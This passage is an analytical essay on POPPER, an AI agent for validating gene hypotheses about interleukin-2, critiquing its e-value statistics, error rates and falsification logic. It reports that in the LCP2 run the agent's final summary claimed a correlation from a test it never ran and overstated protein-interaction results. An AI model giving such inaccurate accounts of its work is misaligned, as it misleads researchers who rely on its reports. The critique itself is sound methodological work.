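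One published POPPER run shows how dependence between tests can inflate their combined e-value. To test whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER ran four tests on the same table of gene activity in human tissues. Their *p*-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and the e-values multiply to 20.9. But three of the tests examined essentially the same correlation, first directly, then after adjusting for general gene activity, and then in comparison with random genes, so there is no guarantee that the later bets were fair once the first result was known. The four e-values average only 2.3, and this average would be valid despite the dependence if the tests had been fixed in advance. The hypothesis is true, but these tests gave much less evidence for it than a valid e-value of 20.9 would.

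A large total can also come from testing the wrong claim. In a run on the gene RAB39A, the agent planned to test whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2, but instead tested whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself. The *p*-value was 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, the total was about a million, and POPPER validated a false hypothesis.

Even if the limit holds for each hypothesis, most validated hypotheses can be false. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and POPPER performs as it did on interleukin-2, it will validate about 29 true ones and 78 false ones. Huang and colleagues mention this problem and suggest a procedure that uses e-values to limit the expected share of discoveries that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) develops this kind of approach for AI agents that look for unwanted behaviour in other models. The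 approach still relies on valid e-values for each hypothesis.

### Does POPPER try to falsify the AI's hypothesis?

Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses. POPPER instead tries to refute the null hypothesis that a gene has no effect. If it succeeds, it declares the AI's hypothesis validated. If it fails, it reports insufficient evidence and moves on to the next test, so no result can count as a refutation of the AI's hypothesis.

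The best reply is that refuting the null hypothesis can be a severe test of the alternative. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), an excerpt from Mayo's book, notes that people often compare Popper's view with that of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that experiments exist to give the facts a chance to disprove the null hypothesis. If POPPER would validate a false hypothesis at most 10% of the time, a validated hypothesis has passed with a severity of at least 0.9. By Mayo's standard, the test can be severe even though the system never announces a refutation, as long as the system would probably not have validated a false hypothesis.

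This reply depends on the first of the three conditions, and the run on the gene LCP2 shows how easily that condition can fail. The total was only 0.41 after three tests. The fourth found that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere (*p* = 0.00008), which raised the total to 22.7. But a gene can be active in immune tissues without regulating interleukin-2. The relevance screen mentioned this possibility and still gave the test a score of 0.8. In the RAB39A run, the design agent had rejected the same kind of test for this reason. LCP2 does regulate interleukin-2, but many genes that don't would also have passed the decisive test.

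The final summary overstated this evidence. It reported a strong correlation from the first test, which the agent never ran because it wrongly treated the genes as missing from the table. It also reported significant protein interactions from the second test, which found three proteins that interact with the LCP2 protein, but none that were on the agent's list for the interleukin-2 pathway.

The measured error rates don't cover confounded hypotheses, in which something else produces the predicted association. Shuffling the columns removes every association, so the 8% to 10% applies only to wrong hypotheses whose variables are unrelated. If one in five wrong hypotheses about interleukin-2 were confounded and passed POPPER's tests as often as a true one, the false pass rate would rise from 8% to 18%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 7 to about 3. Training leakage can't be detected with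 shuffled data either, because remembering which tests succeed on the real tables doesn't help an agent when the tables are scrambled.

More data wouldn't solve the problem. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) argues that if the true cause is missing from the data, measuring more variables more precisely will eventually produce statistically sound associations that people mistake for causes.

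False hypotheses taken from real data would be a better trial. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), a system for medical evidence, estimates its false-positive rate on pairs of exposures and outcomes that should be unrelated in theory. This leaves the other patterns in the data intact. For POPPER, the most useful false hypotheses to plant would be about genes that are active in immune cells but don't regulate interleukin-2. The laboratory screen that supplied the true hypotheses could help identify these genes.

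Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as proof that agents can already look for flaws in claims instead of only building a case for them. But they point out that it has only reanalysed existing data so far, although its design also allows physical experiments. For example, a laboratory could switch off LCP2 in immune cells and measure how much interleukin-2 they produce. If the gene is active in those cells but doesn't regulate interleukin-2, production should stay the same.
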